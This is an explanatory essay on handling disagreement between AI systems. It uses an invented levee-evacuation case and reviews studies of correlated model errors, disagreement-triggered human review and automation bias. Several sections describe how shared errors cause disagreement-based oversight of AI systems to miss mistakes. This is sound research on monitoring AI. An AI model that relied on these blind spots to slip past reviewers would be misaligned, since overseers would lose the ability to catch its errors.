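# Human-only decisions when AI systems disagree

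## What can be done when AI systems disagree?

Organisations increasingly put the same question to more than one AI system. Sometimes the systems give incompatible answers or recommendations on the same case, which is called AI divergence. The people in charge must then choose among several ways to proceed before anyone knows which system is right. One option is the human-only path, in which people decide without seeing any AI recommendation on the case.

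In an invented example, a town has 900 homes on low ground behind a levee. At seven in the evening, after two days of rain, the town's emergency manager has two AI flood forecasts. System A gives a 35% chance that the river will top the levee and recommends evacuating the low ground. System B gives a 10% chance and recommends that everyone stay. The river should peak around seven the next morning and clearing the homes takes six hours, so an evacuation order has to go out by one in the morning. Evacuating is also dangerous, because some residents of a care home on the low ground would travel badly at night. The manager also has contextual information, meaning relevant facts that a person has and the AI system does not. She knows that on Tuesday a contractor left a gap in the temporary barrier on top of the levee.

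Some places are already close to this situation. Dublin is due to get AI flood alerts up to 21 hours before severe weather, from a system that draws on a decade of city council data, according to The Irish Times' *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (2026). A flood plan for Adamawa State in Nigeria relies on two forecasting systems, the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) and Google's Flood Hub. In September 2025 the forecasts reached thresholds the planners had set in advance, which released $7 million for early action, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025). GloFAS simulates rivers with physical equations, so the two are not strictly a pair of AI systems. But ECMWF, the European weather centre that does the computing for GloFAS, has now built an AI flood model too, and its paper *AIFL* (2026) compares that model with Google's.

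### What makes a forecast good

A yes-or-no forecast can turn out in four ways, and the *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a World Meteorological Organization guide to checking forecasts, gives their standard names. In flood forecasting, a hit is a flood that the system forecast and that happened. A false alarm is a forecast flood that didn't happen. A miss, or missed case, is a flood that happened when the system had forecast none. A correct negative is a night when the system forecast no flood and none happened.

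Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that turn out right. The guide works through a made-up year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives, which makes 304 right out of 365, or 83%. But nearly a third of the rain warnings were false, and more than a fifth of the wet days had no warning. Accuracy doesn't show either problem, and it becomes less informative as the event becomes rarer. If the river tops the levee one night in ten years, a system that forecast "no flood" every night would be useless despite being right more than 99.9% of the time.

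Developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. ECMWF calls its AI model conservative, meaning that a flood almost certainly follows an alert but the model misses some floods, especially the rarest. A town might well prefer fewer missed floods and more false alarms. According to the WMO guide, forecasters may be right to overforecast on purpose and accept the false alarms when a miss would have very serious consequences.

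The two systems in the invented town give probabilities, which need a different test. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted event happens. Meteorologists call this reliability. If system A is calibrated, the river should top the levee on about 35 of every 100 nights that A puts at 35%. One night's outcome cannot show whether either system is calibrated. Both may be calibrated and still give different numbers this evening, for example if one works from upstream gauges and the other from radar.

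Whether to advise evacuation depends on both the probability of a flood, p, and what the town stands to lose. Let C be the cost of evacuating and L the loss that evacuating would prevent if the flood came. Evacuating is worth it on average when p times L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If L is five times C, the threshold is 20%, and only A's forecast exceeds it.

Now suppose instead that both systems had put the chance at 25%, but A's supplier had set the threshold at 20% and B's supplier at 40%. The manager would still see "go" and "stay" on her screen, even though the systems agreed about the river. The suppliers would be disagreeing about how to weigh a bad night for care home residents against a drowning, which is not a forecasting question. So it is worth asking for the probabilities and thresholds as well as the advice.

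### The routes

The manager can follow one system, combine the two answers, consult another system, decide herself after considering the advice, have people decide without it, or take the default action.

Following one system works best if the town chose it beforehand, based on its record for this river. A manager who chooses at seven in the evening may simply pick the system that gives the answer she already preferred. If system A's forecast sets off the sirens with no human decision in between, the decision is automated. Either way, the town accepts that system's balance of false alarms and misses, and its failure to account for the gap in the barrier.

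Forecasters routinely combine predictions. Xinhua's *AI models improve long-term flood forecasting* (2026) describes a team that merged several AI models' predictions for a river basin in Illinois into one forecast. In the invented town, a simple average gives 22.5%, just above the 20% threshold, so the town evacuates. At a threshold of 25%, it would not. Recommendations without probabilities are harder to combine because "go" and "stay" can't be averaged. The town would need a rule. It could evacuate if either system recommends it, which means more false alarms and fewer misses, or only if both do, which means the reverse. On this night, the town would evacuate under the first rule but not the second. Whoever wrote the rule would then have made the decision, possibly years ago and with a different river in mind.

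A third system would break the tie arithmetically, but its answer adds little if it learned from the same river records as system B and repeats B's mistake. Errors are correlated when different systems make them on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A third system also takes time to run, and its answer could be 20%.

If the manager decides with both forecasts in view, she is on the AI-assisted path. She becomes a tie-breaker, a person whose judgement settles a disagreement, and she can take the gap in the barrier into account. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested a similar arrangement in *Arguing Machines*. They paired a "black box" system, one whose inner workings the user cannot inspect, with a second system that had learned the same task separately. Whenever the two outputs differed by more than a set amount, the case went to a human supervisor. In their test car,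 a Tesla, a screen displayed both systems' steering commands and alerted the driver to the disagreement, so the driver decided with the advice in view. In a separate trial with photographs, they assumed that the human got every disputed case right. That assumption may be tolerable for pictures with a known label, but it can't be made for an emergency manager, and the outcome depends heavily on how well people judge the cases on which the machines disagree.

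The manager can no longer make a human-only decision herself, because she has read both forecasts, but she can hand the decision to someone who has not. That might be the duty engineer, who would get the gauge readings, the rainfall radar, the levee inspection and the news about the barrier, but not either system's probability or advice. The gauge readings can come through software, since they are still evidence. A percentage chance of flooding would effectively be a recommendation, because the engineer knows the town's threshold.

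How the engineer is alerted also matters. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, distinguishes attention signals, which flag a decision as important without recommending anything, from action signals, which prescribe what to do. "Decide about the low ground by midnight" is an attention signal and keeps the decision human-only. It still reveals a little, because an engineer who knows the procedure will guess that the systems disagree.

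Finally, there is the default action, which is what happens if nobody decides in time. In this town, nobody moves without an order, so the default matches system B's advice. A manager who is still hesitating at two in the morning has followed system B without choosing to.

### Disagreeing with a machine

Most of the research concerns disagreement between one person and one AI system, rather than between AI systems. In medicine, academic writers often treat disagreement between doctor and machine as a question of epistemic authority, or which is better placed to know, according to *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, a project page from TORCH, an Oxford humanities centre. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors the person can make. Under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice, and over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice.

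Berger and colleagues also set out a procedure for such conflicts, in which a person and an AI system judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they differ, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. So a tie-breaker can decide without AI assistance, although the AI system's answer still counts towards the result.

This vocabulary fits less well when two AI systems disagree. The manager cannot defer to "the machine", because there are two. With only two options, she cannot reject both machines either, since any choice agrees with one and contradicts the other. If she evacuates and the river stays down, she has over-relied on system A and under-relied on system B in the same decision. Findings about one person and one system may well apply to her situation, but that inference needs an argument each time.

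### Four jobs for a person in the loop

The usual phrase for keeping people involved, "human in the loop", is a poor guide to what they do. Saxton (2026) complains in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* that it covers at least four arrangements and means very little until someone specifies who has the authority to decide, whether there is time to intervene and whether an override exists. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) similarly write of a "panoply of roles" in *Humans in the Loop*.

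When two AI systems disagree about how to respond to a flood, people can play one of four roles in the decision. The emergency manager can approve a plan, as when system A drafts an evacuation order that takes effect only if she confirms it. She can choose between A's plan and system B's. She can override a plan, as when the sirens will sound at midnight unless she stops them. Or someone can decide from the evidence without having seen either system's recommendation, which is the only one of the four that counts as a human-only decision.

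All four appear on a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) prints the scale in full. At the lowest level, the computer offers no assistance and the human makes every decision. At the next three levels, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, then a few, then one. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the sixth, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. At the top four levels, it acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in how much the human learns about its actions.

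*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises the scale for having a single dimension, which implies that more automation means less human control, and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. The human-only path is a fair example of how that could work. Software can compare the two forecasts and, if they disagree, page the engineer and start the timer, while the engineer alone makes the decision.

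Some later classifications have no such lowest level, so an engineer who never saw the screen doesn't fit into them. The four levels in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) run from "human control" to "human-out-of-the-loop", and even under human control the AI application assists and the user confirms. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and highly involved interaction between person and machine.

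European law leaves room for human-only decisions. The AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able, as appropriate, to decide "in any particular situation, not to use" the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the rule, lists this option separately from disregarding, overriding or reversing the system's output.

Overriding advice differs in practice from never seeing it, because someone who overrides advice has already read it. The 35% stays in the manager's head as a starting point, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself, may already have influenced her. Telling her to ignore the forecasts therefore does not make her decision human-only. If she had written down her own view before opening them, that note would be a human-only judgement, but whatever she decided afterwards would be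 AI-assisted. An engineer who never sees the advice avoids this influence, but cannot learn from it if one of the systems detected something real.

### When to leave the advice out

A town might accept that loss on three occasions. One is when disagreement blocks action, so that the manager's staff keep rerunning the forecasts and phoning the suppliers and no order goes out. Here it helps to have a trigger, which is a condition written down in advance that moves a case to another route. For example, the town's plan might require the duty engineer to decide unaided by midnight if the forecasts differ by more than 20 percentage points at eight o'clock.

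Shortage of time is another problem. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, a United Nations body, points out that flood warnings tend to be less reliable the earlier they come. Waiting therefore usually gives a better forecast, but it also takes time from the six hours that the evacuation needs. The centre's scheme for Nepal eases the problem by splitting the response into a readiness stage and an action stage. The town could do something similar and send the buses to the care home before anyone has decided whether to evacuate it.

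Sometimes all the recommendations are bad. Suppose system A's plan sends everyone along the river road, which floods first, while system B's leaves the care home residents asleep on the ground floor. Working out which system has the better forecast will not help much. Somebody has to come up with another plan, such as sheltering people in the school on the hill.

Each of these cases involves a trade-off between speed, accountability and limiting people's tendency to defer to the machine. Automation is fastest and could sound the sirens at a minute past seven, but if a care home resident died on the road, no person would have decided to move them. Giving the manager the final call makes a named person responsible, but that is all it achieves if she tends to go along with whichever forecast looks more official. The engineer forms his own judgement, but this takes until midnight. If he keeps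 everyone at home and the river tops the levee at seven, he will have to explain to an inquiry why the town paid for a system that gave a 35% chance of flooding and then kept that number from him.

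## What does disagreement between AI systems reveal?

When two AI systems give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement proves even less, because both may be wrong. How much an organisation can conclude from either depends on how often the systems make the same mistakes, which it can't learn from the answers alone.

### Two systems that are each right 90% of the time

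Suppose that two systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and they disagree on the other 18%. When they agree, they are right 81/82, or about 98.8%, of the time.

If both are instead wrong together on 5% of cases, and each still errs on 10%, then each errs alone on 5% and they disagree on only 10%. Both are right on 85%, so an agreed answer is right 85 times in 90, or 94.4%. Neither system has become less accurate, yet an agreed answer is now more than four times as likely to be wrong. Disagreements are also rarer, which the staff could easily mistake for a good sign.

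Correlated errors therefore weaken any trigger that sends a case to a person when the systems disagree. With independent errors, such a trigger catches nine in ten of system A's mistakes. In the correlated example, it catches five in ten, and nobody reviews the rest. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), a paper on sorting computer-security alerts, treats such missed mistakes as a complete failure of oversight because the analyst never gets an alert. In the invented town with the levee, neither forecast accounts for the gap in the barrier. If both had put the chance of flooding at 8%, the difference would have been zero, below the 20-point threshold in the town's plan, and nobody would have called the duty engineer.

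Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, both systems are wrong on a share of cases equal to

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two systems are each 90% accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A joint error rate of 5% therefore means a correlation of about 0.44. That is not extreme, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of language models on a reading task.

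A town can't tell from the disagreement rate which situation it is in. Two independent systems that were each 95% accurate would disagree on 9.5% of cases, almost the same as the correlated pair above, but their agreed answers would be right 99.7% of the time. To tell the two pairs apart, the town would need past cases with known outcomes. If its levee overflows once in ten years, it has hardly any that matter, so it would have to rely on tests from other rivers.

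When two equally accurate systems disagree, each is right half the time, so a system that is 90% reliable overall is no better than a coin toss on the disputed cases. Handing those cases to a person helps only if the person is right about them more than half the time.

### Arguing Machines

Fridman and colleagues made an early case for using disagreement this way, in a 2017 preprint and a 2019 paper. Their trial with photographs used two image-recognition networks and the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard test set. The primary network, ResNet-50, got 25.2% of the pictures wrong on its first guess. The second network, VGG-16, made a different first guess on 23.3% of the pictures. When a human, assumed to make no mistakes, labeled those pictures instead, the error rate fell to 10.7%. On an easier test, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's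 top five guesses, the error rate fell from 8.0% to 2.8%.

Some of that improvement comes from having an infallible human. Sending that human the same number of randomly chosen pictures would have cut the first-guess error rate to 19.3%. Using disagreement to choose the pictures accounts for the large further drop to 10.7%. Combining the two networks' answers without a human barely helped, leaving the error rate at 24.4%.

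Both networks gave the same wrong label to the remaining 10.7% of the pictures, which make up about 14% of those on which the networks agreed. Fridman and colleagues were surprised by how differently the two networks failed, but the same figures also suggest that the networks' errors were far from independent. ImageNet has a thousand labels, so independent errors would rarely match, yet disagreement failed to flag over 40% of the primary network's mistakes.

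For the driving trial, the researchers trained a network to predict steering angles from video and compared its output with that of Tesla's Autopilot. The data covered 420 hours of driving and 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up. If the two steering outputs differed by enough over one second, the method predicted a disengagement within the next five seconds. It was right 90.4% of the time on a test split evenly between periods around disengagements and periods of ordinary driving. But the paper's figures imply that periods around disengagements made up less than 3% of actual driving time, so at the same error rates roughly four alerts in five would be false alarms. Drivers also take the wheel for reasons other than a machine's mistake, such as leaving the motorway.

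### Language models often make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same errors, even when different companies made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The first covered 71 models, and each question had three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the second, which covered 349 models and mostly offered more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

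In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers adjusted for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The pattern still appeared across 130 models. If it holds, an organisation that upgrades both its systems will have fewer errors, but disagreement will expose a smaller share of those that remain.

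A majority vote can fail when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

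A law office that didn't know which model was best would have gained from majority voting, because the average model scored about 0.75 and only four of the 15 beat the vote. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 people guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure doesn't support their inference that the group somehow "knows" the answer. The 87% is more telling, because it means that a lawyer who consults a second model after a wrong answer may well get the same wrong answer again.

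Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel of AI models provides. Nine models from seven companies and research groups judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. A panel of n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which came to 2.2 for these nine. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous answers from nine independent voters would almost certainly have been right. When any model dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so dissent was still a useful warning. Human annotators were more independent of one another, with panels equivalent to roughly four to six independent votes. This is some reason to prefer a person to another model as an extra opinion, although Kohli did not measure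 whether people make the same mistakes as the models.

Pairwise correlations can also make a large panel look safer than it is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found that all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote or choice among the models' answers can be right on a problem that they all get wrong.

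Some apparent shared errors are faults in the test. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will count as making the same mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes carried over from older benchmarks into newer ones, as well as questions with no single best answer. Manrique and colleagues found one faulty question in their own set and several that depended on a document the models hadn't received. Such faults inflate the measured correlation but are unlikely to explain a pattern that recurs across so many tests.

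None of these studies concerns rivers, and flood models differ from language models in their data and design. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting world events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six language models on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events. It was probably higher for later events because models facing something new all rely on how often such things usually happen. Flood systems trained on the same decades of ordinary weather could plausibly do the same on a night of extraordinary weather, when the town most needs a second opinion.

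Running the same system again is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which students put graduate-level science questions to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model, 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

### Finding the mistakes that agreement hides

Gorbett and colleagues asked how much shared error an organisation could find without knowing the right answers. They had pairs of models, drawn from a set of 15, judge whether claims in five collections were true. They took the models' verdicts from their text output and also from probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it treats a claim as true. With probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate model in a pair, compared with half in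 the correlated example above.

Choosing models from different families helped very little. With one type of probe, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The drop was small because part of the joint error is the product of the two models' error rates, p₁p₂, which remains even if the correlation is zero. A buyer who picks a less accurate second system for variety can therefore end up with more shared mistakes than before.

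One way to find shared errors without an answer key is to give both systems a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both systems accept both statements, they certainly share an error. But the check can't catch systems that accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the collection. A flood model that gives a single probability would always pass this check, however wrong it was.

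Checking the systems' confidence is more promising. When the researchers ranked agreed claims by how close either probe had come to the opposite verdict, 23% of the closest tenth were false, compared with 10% of agreed claims overall. In the town, the engineer could likewise review some nights when both systems output "stay" but one is only just below its threshold. He should probably also review a few random nights, since he would otherwise miss mistakes that both systems make confidently.

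Disagreement between AI systems is a good reason for a person to review a case, but agreement is a poor reason to skip the review. In support of the first point, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a second model's surprise at an answer was a better sign of error than the first model's own uncertainty. An audit of German health insurers' websites applied both points. According to *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), disagreement between two models can be used to queue cases for human review, but agreement "cannot close a case".

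### Facts, interpretation and values

When two AI systems disagree about a fact, such as whether the river will top the levee, at least one of them is wrong. But they can also interpret the question differently, or agree on the facts and weigh the consequences differently, and in those cases there may be no mistake.

Language models often differ over interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's written rules for its models, with only moderate agreement among them. One answer laid out a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 found nothing false in it, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it omitted established theories. Both models had the same curriculum to judge, but they differed over whether the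 rule on accuracy covers omissions.

*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) had nine models score political groups on their stance towards the governing order. The models disagreed about Ennahda, a Tunisian party that opposes President Kais Saied's order but defends the republican order of 2011. Of the 22 sharpest disagreements, 64% were about which order was meant or how to weigh a group's attitude to it, 18% were about facts, and 18% came from confused definitions. These percentages are rough because language models classified the disagreements and often differed with one another.

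In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose distinguishing kinds of disagreement by comparing the systems' written reasoning as well as their answers. If two systems give similar reasoning but different answers, they probably weigh the same considerations differently, and the case goes to a person. If their reasoning differs too, they have probably interpreted the case differently, and the next step is to gather more context before involving a person. Cases with matching answers are handled automatically unless the risk is high or the law requires human involvement.

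The procedure was tested on 600 online posts that human annotators had already rated for hate speech. Five copies of one model, instructed to stress different concerns, such as harm or free expression, decided whether to keep or remove each post. People disagreed more about the posts that divided the models, which is encouraging. But on a scale from 0 to 1, human disagreement averaged 0.78 where the models reasoned alike and 0.75 where they didn't, a gap too small to show that the method separates conflicts of values from differences of interpretation. On the 24 posts where the models' reasoning and answers both matched, which the procedure would normally settle automatically, human disagreement still averaged 0.64.

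It is simpler to ask what each system was predicting. Suppose system A's 35% is the chance that any water comes over the levee, and system B's 10% is the chance that water reaches people's homes. Both could be calibrated. The manager could resolve the difference by phoning each supplier, but not by getting another forecast. The town could then write down which event it cares about.

If both systems are forecasting the same event, the disagreement is about facts, and a person can settle it by finding evidence that the systems lack. The engineer, for example, can inspect the barrier. If he has only the gauge readings that both systems already use, his opinion is just a third forecast and may be less accurate than theirs.

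Someone with the authority to choose must settle a disagreement about values, such as where to set the threshold for evacuating. The engineer can't find the answer at the levee, and his training doesn't give him any special standing to decide. The town council could set the threshold in advance. If it hasn't, the emergency manager will have to set it herself during the night.

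## Do people defer to the machine, and can that be prevented?

Handing a disputed case to a person is useful only if that person judges the case instead of repeating a machine's answer. Automation bias takes two forms. People miss problems the machine doesn't flag, because they look less carefully without an alert. They also follow the machine when it is wrong, sometimes despite contrary evidence in front of them. In the invented town, the duty engineer makes the first kind of error if he skips the levee inspection because both forecasts are low. The emergency manager makes the second if she knows about the gap in the barrier and still accepts system B's 10%.

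In breast screening, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when an AI tool failed to mark a cancer, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie. The readers also looked at those images less often and for less time, so they may have missed the cancers because they didn't look hard enough.

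The earlier benchmark for how people follow wrong answers is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They showed readers suggested scores on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying mammograms, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, readers were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were right 45.5% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and beginners 19.8%, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review written for sonographers. The experiment compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the same readers would have done without any. Sánchez also cautions in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, that the evidence of harm comes from small or non-randomised studies,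 so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 63% of the time without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers gave it 63% of the time either way. Nine readers are too few to establish that experts don't defer to false marks, and the mammogram results suggest they do.

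### A machine that gets steadily worse

A single planted error is hard to spot, but a machine that fails more and more often should be easier to catch. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

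Physicians who saw the AI's advice were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by copying the AI. In the second, third and fourth, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians who judged without it, whose accuracy did not decline significantly from block to block.

Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though all ten recommendations in the last block were wrong. The physicians never learned the right answers, so they had only what they heard to weigh against the system's reported 96% accuracy. Contrary evidence may not have been enough anyway. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) conclude in *Doctors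 vs. Algorithms* that physicians have trouble learning from evidence that conflicts with an AI system's suggestions.

Half the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so every physician who switched to its answer gave up a right one. The physicians who classified first were right 52% of the time in that block, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Going by the spread of scores in the paper, the standard error of that gap is about seven percentage points, so the reversal could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the expected benefit.

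### Judging first

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 members of the public in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI system gave an assessment that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

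The 66%, though, is for answers people gave before they saw the machine's wrong assessment. When the same people then saw it and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% ended up with the right verdict, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31% of those who judged first ended up right in all three cases with bad advice, compared with 30% of those who saw the advice first.

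The two papers' results largely agree. In both, people made better judgements before seeing bad advice, but judging first did not protect their final answers. In the heart-sound trial, judging first even appeared to do some harm. If that wasn't chance, one possible reason is the 96% accuracy figure given to the physicians, since Agudo and colleagues gave their participants no figure. Another is repetition. A physician who has committed to "normal" and then reads "abnormal" has been openly contradicted, and by the last block this had happened many times. The physicians' confidence in their first answers fell even though those answers got no worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the machine. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians came to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

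Earlier studies were more encouraging. In one described by Agudo and colleagues, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its answer did better, although they still followed it too often. In another, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and they were most accurate when they gave a judgement both before and after seeing the algorithm's. Judging first may therefore help with some tasks, but an organisation shouldn't rely on it without testing it on its own tasks.

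The Spanish experiments also show that bad advice can impair people's judgement even when they don't adopt it. Only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment accepted the wrong assessment. Another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which matched neither the witness statements nor the machine's assessment. An organisation that measures automation bias by counting how often staff adopt the machine's answer would overlook those 67 people.

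Hiding the advice after people had seen it didn't help either. The group that saw the assessment first gave its own judgement on a later screen, where the assessment no longer appeared, and only 37% were right. This is some evidence that the emergency manager can't make her decision human-only by closing the forecast window.

### Several machines at once

Each of these experiments used a single machine. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people online and gave them advice from panels of AI systems. In the main experiment, 260 participants each saw 50 short profiles and answered one of three questions about them: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. They answered, saw the advice of one, three or five systems, and answered again. Each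 system was a simple decision tree that was right on exactly 70% of the cases. The participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

Final accuracy was slightly higher with three systems than with one, at about 74% versus 71% on income and 68% versus 64% on dating. There was no significant difference on reoffending. Using five systems did not improve accuracy further.

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect on reliance. The table shows how often participants switched to the majority answer of a five-system panel after disagreeing with it.

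| Prediction | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissent clearly weakened the majority's influence on judgments about reoffending and dating. For income, the drop from 88% to 74% was not statistically significant.

Unanimous panels were persuasive even when they were wrong. In the three-system panels, participants who had started with the right answer kept it against a unanimous wrong panel only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. If one system dissented from the wrong majority, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. But dissent also made people less likely to follow correct advice. When participants had started with the wrong answer on income, they switched to the right one 90% of the time if the panel was unanimous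 and correct, but only 46% of the time if just two of the three systems were correct.

When the systems split three to two, participants mostly kept their first answer, and their accuracy did not improve. On the income and reoffending tasks, they also became less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but it may have been partly reasonable. If the systems' errors were independent, a three-to-two majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as one system alone. The trees all learned from the same 500 cases, so the true figure was probably lower. Still, participants switched to a single system's answer 33% to 54% of the time, depending on the task, which is more often than they switched to a three-to-two majority. Seeing machines disagree may make people less willing to take advice that they would have taken from one machine.

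In a further experiment, giving the systems names, faces and a conversational style had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed them.

None of the panels had two systems, as the emergency manager does. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, each working with two AI agents. On collaborative questions, each team gave its own answer, saw the agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 43% of the time and the final answers 82%, which was better than the players or the agents did alone.

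Teams switched 82% of the time when both agents gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one was right. Teams did worst when their first answer was wrong and one agent agreed with it. They then failed to follow correct advice 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% of opportunities overall.

When two systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, one recommendation will always match what the manager already thought. If A recommends evacuating and B recommends staying, a manager who was leaning towards staying can point to B's forecast. The result comes from quiz questions, which have many possible answers, while a flood decision has two, so applying it to her is an inference. But it suggests that two conflicting recommendations may do more to confirm a first impression than to correct it.

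### When people reject good advice

The quiz teams failed to take good advice more often than they followed bad advice. They switched from a correct answer to an agent's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, though this rose above 10% when both agents agreed on the wrong answer. Researchers have also found under-reliance among radiologists and fact-checkers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply obey machines.

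*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes physicians who often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and who accept wrong suggestions that fit what they already believe. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors without it scored 74%. Access helped the doctors very little, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. They may have rejected good answers or asked the model poor questions, and the scores don't show which.

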